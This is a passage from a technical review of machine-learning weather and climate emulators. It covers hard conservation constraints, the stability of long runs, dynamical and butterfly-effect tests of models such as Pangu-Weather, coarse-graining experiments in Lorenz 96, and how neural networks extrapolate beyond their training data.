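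A *hard constraint* is part of the model itself, so the output satisfies the law for every input, including those outside the training regime, as the argument requires. The network can predict all but one term in a budget and calculate the last from the law, or a fixed final step can adjust the output until the budget closes.

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) compared the two methods in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*. Their networks replaced the formulas for clouds and convection in a climate model of an ocean-covered planet. Each network took 304 numbers describing a column of air and predicted more than 200 others, which had to satisfy four laws covering energy, water and two kinds of radiation.

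Increasing the weight of the soft constraint reduced violations of the conservation laws but increased the prediction error. With the hard constraint, the network satisfied the laws to within about a billionth of a per cent. Its mean squared error was no lower than the best unconstrained network's, but stayed within 3 per cent of it.

The benefit was confined to certain combinations of outputs. The constrained network better predicted the total heating and moistening of a column, a sum that appears in the energy law, but its predictions of the individual parts of that sum, and of rainfall, were not consistently better. The outputs it calculated from the laws had larger errors than the rest, although giving them more weight in training could correct this. Beucler and colleagues also warn that a network can obey conservation laws and still generalise poorly far outside its training data, for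 example to the tropics of a warmer climate.

### Correcting the global budgets of a weather model

Sha and colleagues applied hard constraints to a complete weather model. They trained FuXi on ERA5 data for 1979–2018, once in the ordinary way and once with a series of corrections after every six-hour step:

1. Set negative values of humidity and rainfall to zero.
2. Adjust humidity in the lower atmosphere so that the total mass of dry air stays at its starting value.
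3. Multiply rainfall everywhere by one factor so that the global water budget closes.
4. Adjust temperature everywhere so that the change in the atmosphere's energy matches the predicted flows at its top and at the surface.

With P for rainfall at one place, and P̄, Ē and ΔW̄ for the global totals of rainfall, evaporation and the increase in stored water over the step, the rainfall correction is

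P_new = P × (Ē − ΔW̄) / P̄

The order matters, because the dry-air correction changes humidity and therefore the water budget. The corrections also have to be in place during training, which took about a fifth longer in the single-step stage. Sha and colleagues then tested both models on 2020 and 2021:

| | FuXi without corrections | FuXi with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Dry-air imbalance | order of 10¹⁴ kg | 80–95% smaller |
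| Energy imbalance | order of 10¹⁶ W | order of 10⁹ W |
| Rainfall score compared with HRES | about 20% worse on days 1 and 2 | slightly worse up to day 3, then 5–7% better |
| Energy in small-scale features | too low | equally low |

The water imbalance fell by a factor of at least a million. Small imbalances remain because the computer rounds its numbers.

The rainfall score improved mainly because the corrected model predicted less false drizzle. The uncorrected model kept predicting light rain over the Sahara, the South Pole and other dry places. During training, if the network spreads drizzle over a desert, the global total becomes too high, and the correction reduces rainfall everywhere, including where the forecast was right. This raises the training error, which the network can lower by predicting less drizzle.

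Sha and colleagues found that both versions of FuXi forecast extreme rain about as well as HRES. The correction helped the model distinguish dry weather from light rain, which has little to do with forecasting an unprecedented downpour.

Temperature, pressure and wind errors also fell slightly, mostly from day four onwards. The schemes contributed less than the typical gains of 5 per cent, and up to 10 per cent for humidity, attributed to them in the paper's conclusion. In the results, these percentages measure the lead over HRES, much of which the uncorrected FuXi already had. The study also compares only two trained models, so some of the difference between them could be due to chance.

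### A closed budget with wrong terms

A simple example shows what a global correction can and cannot do. Suppose a model predicts global averages of 3.0 mm of evaporation and 2.2 mm of precipitation a day, with stored water rising by 0.5 mm. Evaporation exceeds precipitation by 0.8 mm, so 0.3 mm a day is missing. At least three corrections would close the budget:

| Correction | Evaporation | Precipitation | Change in stored water |
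|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.5 |
| Multiply precipitation by 2.5/2.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Multiply evaporation by 2.7/3.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 | +0.5 |
| Raise the change in stored water | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 |

Multiplying precipitation by 2.5/2.2 increases it everywhere by about 14 per cent. A storm predicted in the wrong valley stays there and becomes wetter. False drizzle of 0.2 mm over a desert becomes 0.23 mm. If the model predicts 40 mm for a town that will get 80 mm, the corrected forecast is about 45 mm.

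The corrected precipitation total may also be wrong. If the error was in evaporation, which should have been 2.7 mm, then the predicted precipitation of 2.2 mm was right and the correction made it wrong. The budget would then balance with two wrong terms instead of one, and the imbalance that revealed the error would be gone.

In terms of the errors e in evaporation, precipitation and storage, a closed budget requires only that

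e_E − e_P − e_W = 0

Here the errors are +0.3, +0.3 and 0, which satisfy the equation. Beucler and colleagues derive the general result that exact conservation makes errors offset one another but does not make them small. Conservation rules out some wrong states but is not enough to determine the right one. On the grid used by Sha and colleagues, for example, one global equation constrains 65,160 rainfall values. Separate budgets for each column of air are stricter, but they include another uncertain term, the water that winds carry in and out.

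The climate emulator ACE2-SOM, which combines a learned atmosphere with a simple physical ocean, has made this kind of mistake. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* that when carbon dioxide abruptly quadrupled in this model, water in the air increased far too quickly, by almost 10 mm in 90 days. This error in stored water led to an error in rainfall, because the correction step reduced rainfall to keep the water budget closed. The initial reduction was nearly 1 mm a day, about ten times the decrease in the physics-based model that ACE2-SOM emulates.

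Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, tested both ways of closing the budget. They also quadrupled carbon dioxide, but in a version of ACE that does not take it as an input. A physical radiation code calculated how the extra gas would heat the air, and they added that heating to the emulator's temperatures at each step. In the reference simulation, global rainfall and evaporation then fell by about 0.1 mm a day within two weeks. More carbon dioxide slows the atmosphere's loss of heat to space and the surface, so less heat from condensing water is needed to balance that loss.

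The standard ACE was trained once with rainfall as the adjustable term and once with evaporation. Both versions conserved water, but neither gave a response of the right size, and the evaporation version's response was in the wrong direction.

### Solving some of the equations

A hybrid model such as NeuralGCM builds in the equations of motion as well as the totals. In simplified form, it advances the atmosphere by

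x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt × [D(x) + NN(x)]

D stands for the equations of large-scale flow and NN for the learned terms. The network works on one column of air at a time, like the approximate formulas in a physics-based model.

This split determines where the model has to extrapolate. A pressure difference accelerates the air according to the equations of motion, even if the pattern never occurred in ERA5. A fitted function still determines how much rain falls from that air, and it may be wrong outside the conditions it was trained on. One version of NeuralGCM predicts precipitation and calculates evaporation as the remainder of the water budget, while another does the reverse. As in the worked example, this choice determines which term absorbs the errors.

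Mahesh and colleagues also ran their carbon dioxide test on NeuralGCM, and its rainfall changed in the right direction, unlike rainfall in the standard ACE. They could not check the size of the change, because NeuralGCM learned from ERA5 and there is no reanalysis of an Earth with suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide. Wessel and colleagues found no clear advantage for NeuralGCM in their test on record heat.

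The carbon dioxide experiment reversed this split, with ACE supplying the winds and weather and the radiation code supplying the physics of the changed gas. The emulator could then respond to a change in carbon dioxide, which was not among its inputs. This approach works only if the learned part responds correctly to the extra heating, and the standard ACE did not.

Messori and colleagues found that hybrid systems deliver some of the largest and most consistent gains for extreme weather. However, their definition of "hybrid" includes systems in which machine learning corrects a finished physics-based forecast, so those gains are not direct evidence for building physical laws into a network.

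### Drift in long runs

Supporters of constraints can reply that a closed budget is useful even if it does not identify the right state, because a small imbalance that always has the same sign adds up over time. The air above one square metre of ground weighs about ten tonnes, and warming it by 1 °C takes about ten million joules. A spurious gain of 1 watt would warm it by less than 0.1 °C over a ten-day forecast but by about 3 °C in a year, if nothing offset the gain. Beucler and colleagues point out that such false heating can exceed the warming effect of greenhouse gases, which climate projections are used to study.

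The results for FuXi fit this argument. The corrections kept the mass of dry air nearly constant and brought the average change in total energy back to near zero, and the improvement in forecast scores grew with lead time. In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) report that their emulator conserves dry air and moisture exactly and remains stable for any number of steps. Clark and colleagues cite a 1,000-year run.

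But constraints may not be the only reason for this stability. The original ACE had none, and its dry-air mass fluctuated but did not drift over several years. A fair test would compare long runs of otherwise identical models with and without the constraints.

Constraints do not guarantee stability either. Clark and colleagues built a newer emulator that conserves dry air, water and energy, and ran it for 1,000 years in each of four climates. Three runs were stable. In year 506 of the fourth, winds in the stratosphere fluctuated and the stratosphere's water content fell almost to zero within a year. The global near-surface temperature then rose by 1.6 °C in about eight years.

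An energy constraint does not rule out such a jump. It requires changes in the atmosphere's energy to match the energy flows the model predicts at the top of the atmosphere and at the surface. If those predictions are wrong, the energy budget can balance at the wrong temperature. Clark and colleagues do not know what caused the jump, though their tests suggest the energy constraint was not the main cause.

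### Whether the data matter more

An opposing view is that a model learns the right physics mainly from the right examples. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) makes this argument for a simple emulator that predicts global temperature from emissions. Its method trains the emulator, tests it on target scenarios and calculates how each part of the training data affected the error. It then adjusts the emissions in the training data and repeats these steps.

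Clark and colleagues tested constraints and data together. In the simulations used for earlier versions of ACE2, warm seas nearly always came with high carbon dioxide, so a network could not reliably tell their effects apart. The team therefore ran nine new five-year simulations with SHiELD, a physics-based model, in which the sea warmed by 1 °C a year. Every 30 days, the carbon dioxide concentration jumped to a random value between a quarter and four times a central level.

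They then trained emulators with and without these simulations, and with and without the energy constraint. Each of the four combinations had two random starting points, and every model drew on the same total of 90 simulated years. The test was a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, averaged over 36 starting dates. In SHiELD, the stratosphere cooled by about 7 °C over some 60 days and the lower atmosphere warmed gradually. The emulators' temperatures responded as follows:

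| Training data | Without the energy constraint | With the energy constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Sea temperature and carbon dioxide linked | Too fast | Slower, but still too fast |
| Simulations with independent changes added | Close to SHiELD | Close to SHiELD |

The energy constraint helped when the data were poor, but it could not make up for the combinations missing from the data. With the new simulations, the emulator approximately conserved energy even without the constraint. This is strong evidence that better data can make the energy constraint unnecessary for this task. The evidence is weaker for the other constraints, because all eight models conserved dry air and water exactly.

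Training data also influence other aspects of physical behaviour. In a simple chaotic system, Hassanzadeh and colleagues kept the architecture and training objective the same and found that how quickly small errors grew depended on how much fine detail the training data contained.

Mahesh and colleagues provide the best counterexample, because they corrected ACE's response to carbon dioxide without changing the training data. The standard ACE mixes information from the whole globe when it predicts rainfall. The researchers suspected that this made it respond badly to a small, nearly uniform heating, which never occurs in ordinary weather. They added networks that use only the local column of air, or that column and its neighbours for rainfall and evaporation. The modified model reproduced the direction and size of the global response.

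The model's design was chosen using the response to quadrupled carbon dioxide in two simulated years, so success at that level is not a fully independent test. But the model also responded correctly to halved, doubled and eightfold concentrations, which were not used in its training or design. Its regional rainfall patterns were less accurate, with too small a contrast between land and sea.

A physical assumption about where rain comes from worked here, while a conservation law alone had failed on the same data. Both count as "building in physics," so success with one kind is little evidence that another will work.

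Better data can also build physics into a model. Clark and colleagues trained the emulator on new simulations from a model that solves physical equations, so it learned the consequences of those equations from examples, along with the physical model's biases. Observations could not have supplied the same examples, because sea temperatures and carbon dioxide have mostly risen together over the period ERA5 covers.

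## Whether accurate forecasts show that the model has learned the dynamics

A network trained only on past weather might still learn how the atmosphere works, because the atmosphere it learns from obeys physical laws. It should then respond correctly to conditions absent from its training data. A network that has only learned which patterns usually follow one another might not. Average scores cannot distinguish the two, since both could forecast ordinary weather well. Researchers have therefore deliberately disturbed the models and compared their responses with theory and physics-based simulations.

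### Textbook experiments with Pangu-Weather

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four classic experiments on Pangu-Weather. They started from a seasonal average of ERA5, which is smoother than any single state in the training data. Pangu-Weather would normally change this average at every step, so they subtracted the change:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

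N is the network, x̄ is the seasonal average, and f is an added forcing, which is zero except in the heating experiment. Without a disturbance, the equation returns x̄ at every step, so any later change is a response to what the researchers added. In all four experiments, the local disturbance spread outwards gradually. The researchers had expected it to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in training prevents the network from linking distant places.

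In the first experiment, the researchers warmed the model's tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 °C a day. Low-level winds converged along the equator and rotating flows formed on either side of it, as theory predicts for steady tropical heating. Over 20 days, a chain of highs and lows spread into higher latitudes and grew. The chain was stronger in the northern hemisphere, where it was winter.

In the second experiment, the researchers placed a trough, an elongated area of low pressure, about 5 km above the western North Pacific. Within two days a surface cyclone formed to its east. By day four the trough lay almost directly above the cyclone, as happens in mature storms, and the disturbance had reached North America. Smaller cyclones also appeared behind the first. They resembled the polar lows that form there in winter and did not appear when the researchers used summer conditions.

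The third experiment was the least like real weather. The researchers lowered the 500 hPa pressure surface by up to 100 m but added no wind. Outside the tropics, wind normally blows along the height contours of a pressure surface, in the balance described in the previous section. Pangu-Weather restored that balance within about six hours:

| Time | Remaining depth of the low | Wind |
|---|---|---|
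| Start | 100 m | None added |
| 1 hour | 89 m | About 5 m/s, towards the low |
| 3 hours | 74 m | Up to about 10 m/s, turning clockwise |
| 6 hours | 58 m | Nearly along the contours |

The Earth's rotation should turn the wind at about this speed. On the equator, where rotation has little effect, the wind turned more slowly.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers placed weak lows in the tropical Atlantic under late-summer conditions. Lows weaker than about 5 hPa did not develop, while stronger ones intensified rapidly and took more northerly tracks, as theory predicts. When they removed all water vapour, a low that had previously intensified died out.

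The third experiment is the best evidence that the network learned more than which patterns occur together. Pangu-Weather first produced a flow towards the low and then turned it, as happens in the real atmosphere. A network that had only learned that wind follows the contours could have added wind along them immediately. The cyclone and hurricane experiments are less demanding tests, because the researchers derived the shapes of the disturbances from ERA5 statistics, which made them look like typical troughs and lows.

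Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model, and most of the agreement they report is qualitative. None of their experiments required the model to produce a storm stronger than those in its training data. In the withheld-cyclone experiment, FourCastNet forecast the tracks of Category 5 storms well but could not forecast their strength. A model may therefore learn some of the dynamics and fail where other parts matter.

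### Tracing a forecast back to its starting state

A sensitivity study starts from a chosen part of the forecast and finds which small changes to the starting state would alter it most. For a neural network, a computer can calculate this by applying the chain rule backwards through every step. If the most influential changes are in the places predicted by theory, that is evidence that the model has learned real causes.

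Hakim and Agrawal's search for a more destructive version of Hurricane Fiona is an example. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane. Alone, these lowered the storm's central pressure from 976 to 954 hPa, while the full set of changes lowered it to 919 hPa. The changes around the hurricane only delayed its northward movement. The largest of the outside changes weakened an upstream trough and moved it slightly west, and the trough then merged with the hurricane, which is a plausible way for such a storm to form.

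In the same study, noise built up in the starting state as the search went on unless the researchers penalised rapid changes in the first hour. A large calculated sensitivity therefore may not correspond to a real weather feature. The sensible result for Fiona is also weak evidence that the model has learned the dynamics, because NeuralGCM is a hybrid and the result may come from its built-in equations.

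Almeida and colleagues cite work by Baño-Medina and colleagues as showing that deterministic learned models simulate physical laws appropriately. In their own experiments, Almeida and colleagues compared ensembles made with random changes to the starting state and ensembles made with *bred vectors*, which they obtained by repeatedly running a model from two slightly different states and rescaling the difference. This procedure picks out the patterns that grow fastest in the current weather. The two kinds of ensemble had about the same skill. Either kind of change can thus produce a useful ensemble, but this does not establish that the errors grow for the right physical reasons.

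### Ordinary chaos and the butterfly effect

In any chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is useless. In the simplest case they grow at a fixed rate λ, so an initial error e₀ becomes e₀ × exp(λt), and the time until it reaches an unacceptable size E is

T = (1/λ) × ln(E / e₀)

If errors double every day, reducing the initial error a thousandfold extends the forecast range by about ten days. Each further thousandfold reduction adds about ten more, without limit.

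The atmosphere seems to behave differently, because it contains motions of many sizes and the smallest change fastest. In its strict sense, the *butterfly effect* means that the smaller an initial error is, the faster it grows at first. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the growth rate is c/eᵖ for an error of size e, with c and p positive. Then

T = (Eᵖ − e₀ᵖ) / (c × p)

However small the initial error e₀ becomes, the forecast horizon T never exceeds Eᵖ/(c × p). Better observations would extend the horizon by less and less, and never past this limit. Simulations suggest that the limit for the atmosphere is about two weeks.

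Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how tiny differences between two simulations grow in three stages. First, they grow very rapidly in thunderstorms and other areas of rising, condensing air, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in the two simulations no longer match. Waves and outflow from the clouds then spread the differences, which finally grow until they affect the largest weather patterns.

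### Tiny disturbances that hardly grow

The same two researchers first tested Pangu-Weather for this effect in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023). They compared it with ICON, a German physics-based model. Each model made five forecasts from slightly different states for 26 June 2021. In one set, the differences were as large as the real uncertainty about the starting state, and in the other they were a thousand times smaller. The researchers measured the spread among the forecasts from the variance of the two horizontal wind components, u and v, about 9 km up:

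spread = var(u) + var(v)

When the starting conditions differed by realistic amounts, Pangu-Weather did fairly well. Its spread shrank on the first day and then grew at a rate similar to ICON's, though after three days it was only about half as large. When the starting differences were tiny, ICON's spread grew very rapidly in the first hours, whereas Pangu-Weather's only tripled over three days. By then it was five orders of magnitude too small. Because the measure of spread squares the wind differences, those differences were too small by a factor of about 300.

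In 2026, Selz and Craig extended the test to Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, forecasts diverged faster at first, but the differences were noise spread evenly over the map instead of concentrated where it rained. For FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, rounding errors caused the fast divergence, which disappeared when the researchers ran the models on a CPU instead of a graphics processor.

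The researchers consider the training data the most likely cause. ERA5 and similar datasets contain errors far larger than the tiny differences being tested, so a network cannot learn from them how such differences grow. Low resolution cannot be the whole explanation, because tiny differences still grew rapidly when the researchers ran ICON with an 80 km grid, which made its output about as smooth as that of most of the learned models.

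This failure may matter little for today's forecasts. Errors in the starting state are currently so large that their growth is mostly the slower kind, on the scale of whole weather systems, which the learned models reproduce. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate on average only if initial errors fell to 10–20 per cent of their current size. They add that it might already matter in certain extreme situations or in the tropics, where thunderstorms play a larger role.

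The main comparison is limited to a single starting date, partly because the finest-resolution ICON runs took 1.3 million processor-hours. It also relies on a simulation as its standard, because nobody can observe two nearly identical Earths.

### Networks that predict the past

No physics-based model can estimate yesterday's weather well from today's. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network based on Pangu-Weather's design to do this by reversing the training pairs. They then chained its steps to estimate the weather further in the past.

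A prediction of the 500 hPa surface counted as skilful while its *anomaly correlation* stayed above 0.6. This is the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the usual values for the date. The forward network's predictions stayed skilful for 9.1 days and the backward network's for 6.5.

Backward prediction should fail almost at once, because the atmosphere is dissipative: friction and mixing continually erase differences. Heat spreading along a metal bar is a simple case. If the temperature pattern consists of waves, a wave with k oscillations per unit length fades as

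amplitude at time t = starting amplitude × exp(−κk²t)

where κ measures how fast heat spreads. Running time backwards changes the minus sign to a plus. Errors then grow exponentially, and the finest ones grow fastest because of the k². In a real calculation, rounding errors alone soon overwhelm the answer.

ERA5 could have made backward prediction easier, because its states draw on later observations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with data from PlaSim, a simplified climate model that uses no observations. Backward prediction worked there too, though the gap between predicting the past and predicting the future was wider. In both datasets, the gap for the 500 hPa surface was widest in the tropics, where clouds and rain make the atmosphere's behaviour harder to reverse.

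The networks estimate which earlier state best fits the present one rather than solving the equations in reverse, so they do not break the second law of thermodynamics. Every state in their training data is realistic, and those data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, where dissipation is strongest.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues' result shows that a network can predict weather skilfully without reproducing one of the atmosphere's basic properties, its irreversibility. The networks' skill at predicting the past could also suggest that they have learned the order of weather events but not the causes, much as someone can describe a familiar film backwards without understanding why anything in it happens. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject that reading, partly because of experiments like Hakim and Masanam's.

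### Controlling what the training data leave out

Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that the missing butterfly effect, the skilful backward prediction and the unexpectedly accurate forecasts all result from *coarse-graining*, the removal of small scales, fast changes or some variables from the training data. Most learned weather models train on data that are coarse-grained in all three ways.

To test the idea, they used the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations that imitates weather on two scales. Eight slow variables X stand for large weather patterns, and each is linked to 32 fast variables Y that stand for small processes such as clouds. With the standard settings, the slow variables follow

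dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁ (Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (Yᵢ,₁ + … + Yᵢ,₃₂)

The terms describe exchange with neighbouring variables, damping, constant driving and the combined effect of the fast variables. The fast variables follow a similar equation, but their damping is ten times stronger.

The researchers trained twelve networks with the same internal layers and squared-error objective. Half predicted forwards in time and half backwards. Some received only the slow variables, and others received both slow and fast variables. The two states in each training pair were one, five or ten solver steps apart, depending on the network.

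Networks trained on the coarsest data behaved like AI weather models. They forecast well and could predict the past, and tiny errors grew slowly at a fixed rate. Networks trained on all variables with the shortest time step behaved much more like the true system, in that backward predictions blew up and tiny errors grew rapidly. But their forecasts of the slow variables had errors about seven times as large as those of the first networks.

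Measured growth rates explain much of the contrast. One time unit corresponds to about five days of weather:

| System | Growth rate of tiny errors in the slow variables, per time unit |
|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 ± 6.3 |
| Network with all variables, one-step pairs | 26.8 ± 6.5 |
| Network with slow variables only, one-step pairs | 3.1 ± 1.8 |
| Network with slow variables only, ten-step pairs | 2.8 ± 1.6 |

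Slower error growth may not be the only reason the coarse networks forecast better. With one-step pairs, the network that received all variables had about seven times the error of the slow-only network after a single step, before errors had time to grow much. Only eight of the 264 values it had to predict were slow variables, so it may have fitted those eight less well.

### Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

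Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a similar test on real weather, using each of Pangu-Weather's four networks, which have different time steps, on its own and without retraining. With 24-hour steps, forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days, and tiny differences grew slowly whatever their size. With one-hour steps, forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. But smaller differences grew faster than larger ones, first at small scales and then at larger scales, as in a physics-based model.

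Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this is the real butterfly effect. Early growth was not necessarily fastest where it rained, and at the smallest scales the spread eventually exceeded what is physically possible. Part of the growth near the poles came from the forecasts becoming unstable. But the researchers ruled out the rounding noise that had made earlier tests misleading, by using more precise arithmetic and checking that forecasts from identical starting states stayed identical.

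Another, simpler possible cause of the loss of skill is that the one-hour network needs 24 steps to cover a day, so it has more chances to accumulate errors. The experiment therefore supports the coarse-graining hypothesis but cannot distinguish more realistic error growth from errors accumulated over more steps. The Lorenz 96 results are clearer on this point because the growth rates there closely match those of the known equations.

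### Why averaging is not the authors' main explanation

Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject blurring towards the conditional mean as the main cause of the missing butterfly effect, although it could plausibly suppress the growth of small differences. They give two reasons. All twelve Lorenz networks were trained on squared error, yet small differences still grew rapidly when the data were nearly complete. Diffusion models such as GenCast, which retain much more fine detail, also fail to show the butterfly effect.

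The first reason is weaker than it seems. When a network receives every variable of a deterministic system, only one future is possible, so there is nothing to average. Without the fast variables, several futures fit the same input, and training on squared error pushes the network to predict their mean. The experiment shows that squared error alone does not remove the butterfly effect, but averaging may still be harmful when the data are coarse.

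The diffusion models are better evidence, but how researchers test them matters. Both groups gave every ensemble member the same random noise to isolate the effect of a tiny difference in the starting state. In normal use, each member gets different noise, which creates spread even from identical starting states. A probabilistic model could therefore represent forecast uncertainty well without reproducing the butterfly effect. This may be one reason GenCast and similar models can give good probabilities for record heat despite missing the butterfly effect.

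### Accurate because of what is missing

If the hypothesis is right, part of the learned models' accuracy comes from leaving physics out. A network can learn the average effect of clouds on a large weather system without predicting each cloud, which avoids the fast-growing errors that such predictions would introduce. This may help explain why forty years of data are enough, even though an earlier estimate was that forecasting from similar past weather would require 10³⁰ years.

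Physics-based modellers also leave things out. Many remove sound waves from their equations because calculating them takes a lot of computing time and they hardly affect the weather. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that small, fast motions carry much of what matters for weather and climate.

High forecast scores are therefore poor evidence that a model has fully learned the dynamics. Pangu-Weather's plausible responses to troughs and heating in Hakim and Masanam's tests are better evidence, but only for the processes those tests involve. Failure to reproduce the butterfly effect does not show that a model has learned no dynamics, since Pangu-Weather has this flaw yet passed those tests.

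Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing small scales contribute to failures on extremes, which is still unknown. The withheld-cyclone experiment suggests that coarse data alone do not cause such failures, because both versions of FourCastNet learned from equally coarse data and only the one trained without strong cyclones failed. Coarse-graining might still determine whether a network can extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones.

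A direct test would vary both factors together:

1. Run a fine-scale physics-based simulation long enough to produce many extreme storms.
2. Prepare several training sets from it, each keeping more small-scale detail than the last.
3. Make a second copy of each set without the strongest storms.
4. Train the same network design on every set and forecast the strongest storms from a separate part of the simulation.

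The useful measure is the difference in error between the two networks at each level of detail, because forecasts may get worse as detail increases even for storms with many precedents. If the difference shrinks as detail increases, the missing physics contributes to failures on unseen extremes, but if it stays the same, the missing examples are the more likely cause. Researchers could first try a version that needs less computing, in Lorenz 96, by removing every episode in which a slow variable exceeds a chosen value.

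## What simple systems with known equations show about extrapolation

In a simple system with a known equation, researchers can change one condition at a time and compute the correct result. They can't do this with the atmosphere, because they can't create a stronger storm or calculate exactly how it would develop. Experiments on simple systems can show whether neural emulators in general fail outside their training regime, and whether giving them the equation prevents this.

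### Straight lines outside the data

Many networks consist of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. With one input x and one layer of units, the network computes

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ × max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ)

Each term in the sum is a straight line with one kink, at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ, so the whole function is a straight line beyond the outermost kink.

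That argument does not show how far away the last kink is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the straight part begins almost at the edge of the training data. They trained networks of various sizes on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in those predictions. They also proved that the predictions of an idealised, infinitely wide network with two layers approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin.

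Suppose a network has learned y = x² perfectly between −1 and 1. The slope at x = 1 is 2, so the straight continuation is 1 + 2(x − 1), or 2x − 1:

| x | Network | Truth | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.21 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The shortfall is (x − 1)², so it is negligible just outside the training range and large further out. The soft cap proposed for weather models differs because it would reduce predictions immediately beyond the old record. The sign of the error depends on the curve. A network that had learned the square root of x up to x = 1 would continue with slope 0.5 and predict 2.5 at x = 4, where the truth is 2. Straight-line continuation is therefore not a reason to expect forecasts of extremes to be too weak in general.

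Networks with other types of unit extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the unit's curve closely matches the target function. Two layers of squaring units extrapolated a quadratic function correctly, but four layers did not, because stacking squaring units produces higher powers.

### Where extrapolation succeeds

A ReLU network can learn a linear function everywhere, provided that the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved this for the idealised network and confirmed it in experiments. When they held one input constant during training, or allowed some inputs only one sign, errors outside the training data were much larger. ACE2's early training data had a similar gap because sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels varied together.

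Few physical laws are linear, but a designer can build the nonlinear part into the network and leave only linear steps to learn. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with the shortest route through a network of roads. A standard algorithm repeatedly updates the distance d to each junction u:

new d(u) = minimum over neighbours v of [d(v) + length of the road from v to u]

A graph network whose architecture already takes the minimum over neighbours only has to learn an addition, and it extrapolated well to unfamiliar road maps and road lengths. A network that summed over the neighbours did not extrapolate well, because it had to learn the minimum from examples. GraphCast is also a graph network, but that alone does not help it extrapolate.

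The inputs can carry the nonlinear part instead. For bodies moving under gravity, the acceleration of body u is

a_u = C × Σ m_v (x_v − x_u) / |x_v − x_u|³

where C is a constant, m is mass and x is position. A graph network that received masses, positions and velocities extrapolated poorly to unseen masses and distances. Xu and colleagues then supplied each term of the sum as an input. These inputs contained no new information, but the network now had only to add them up, and it extrapolated much better.

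In both experiments, the change helped much less within the training range, so a benchmark that draws its test cases from that range could show almost none of the benefit. The method also requires someone to know the right form in advance. For example, the input m(x_v − x_u)/|x_v − x_u|³ already contains Newton's law of gravity, which leaves the network little to contribute beyond a constant.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

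A network that isn't given the law might still learn it from data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this on planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

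The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For the eight planets of the real solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the observed points, and the network predicted the rest badly. They repeated the exercise on 10,000 simulated systems, this time with only the strength of the force. A *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, then looked for the law behind the predictions. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. In five samples of solar systems, which Vafa and colleagues call galaxies, the search returned five different formulas:

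| Sample | Formula recovered from the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in every sample, so the task was feasible. Training on pairs of bodies of similar mass did not help, and the search then returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

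In a second test, which did not depend on any formula, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the true masses, positions and velocities, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. A network that represents orbits in Newton's terms should make similar predictions for states in which those quantities are similar. This network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

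The experiment is strong evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the force test gave the network a new task but used orbits from the range it was trained on. The formulas in the table show that the predicted forces do not follow Newton's law, but not what the network calculates instead, because a search for a short formula will return something odd for any set of poor predictions.

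### Fitting an ellipse or calculating a force

The transformer may have failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million km wide, and treated the bins like words in a vocabulary, so the network started training with no information that neighbouring bins were close together. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the trained network had only a blurred map of space. Without accurate positions, it could hardly calculate distances or forces.

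Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain numerical coordinates, with some noise added to the inputs so that the networks learned to correct small errors. What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they received:

| Past positions | Force, variation explained | Shape of the ellipse, variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
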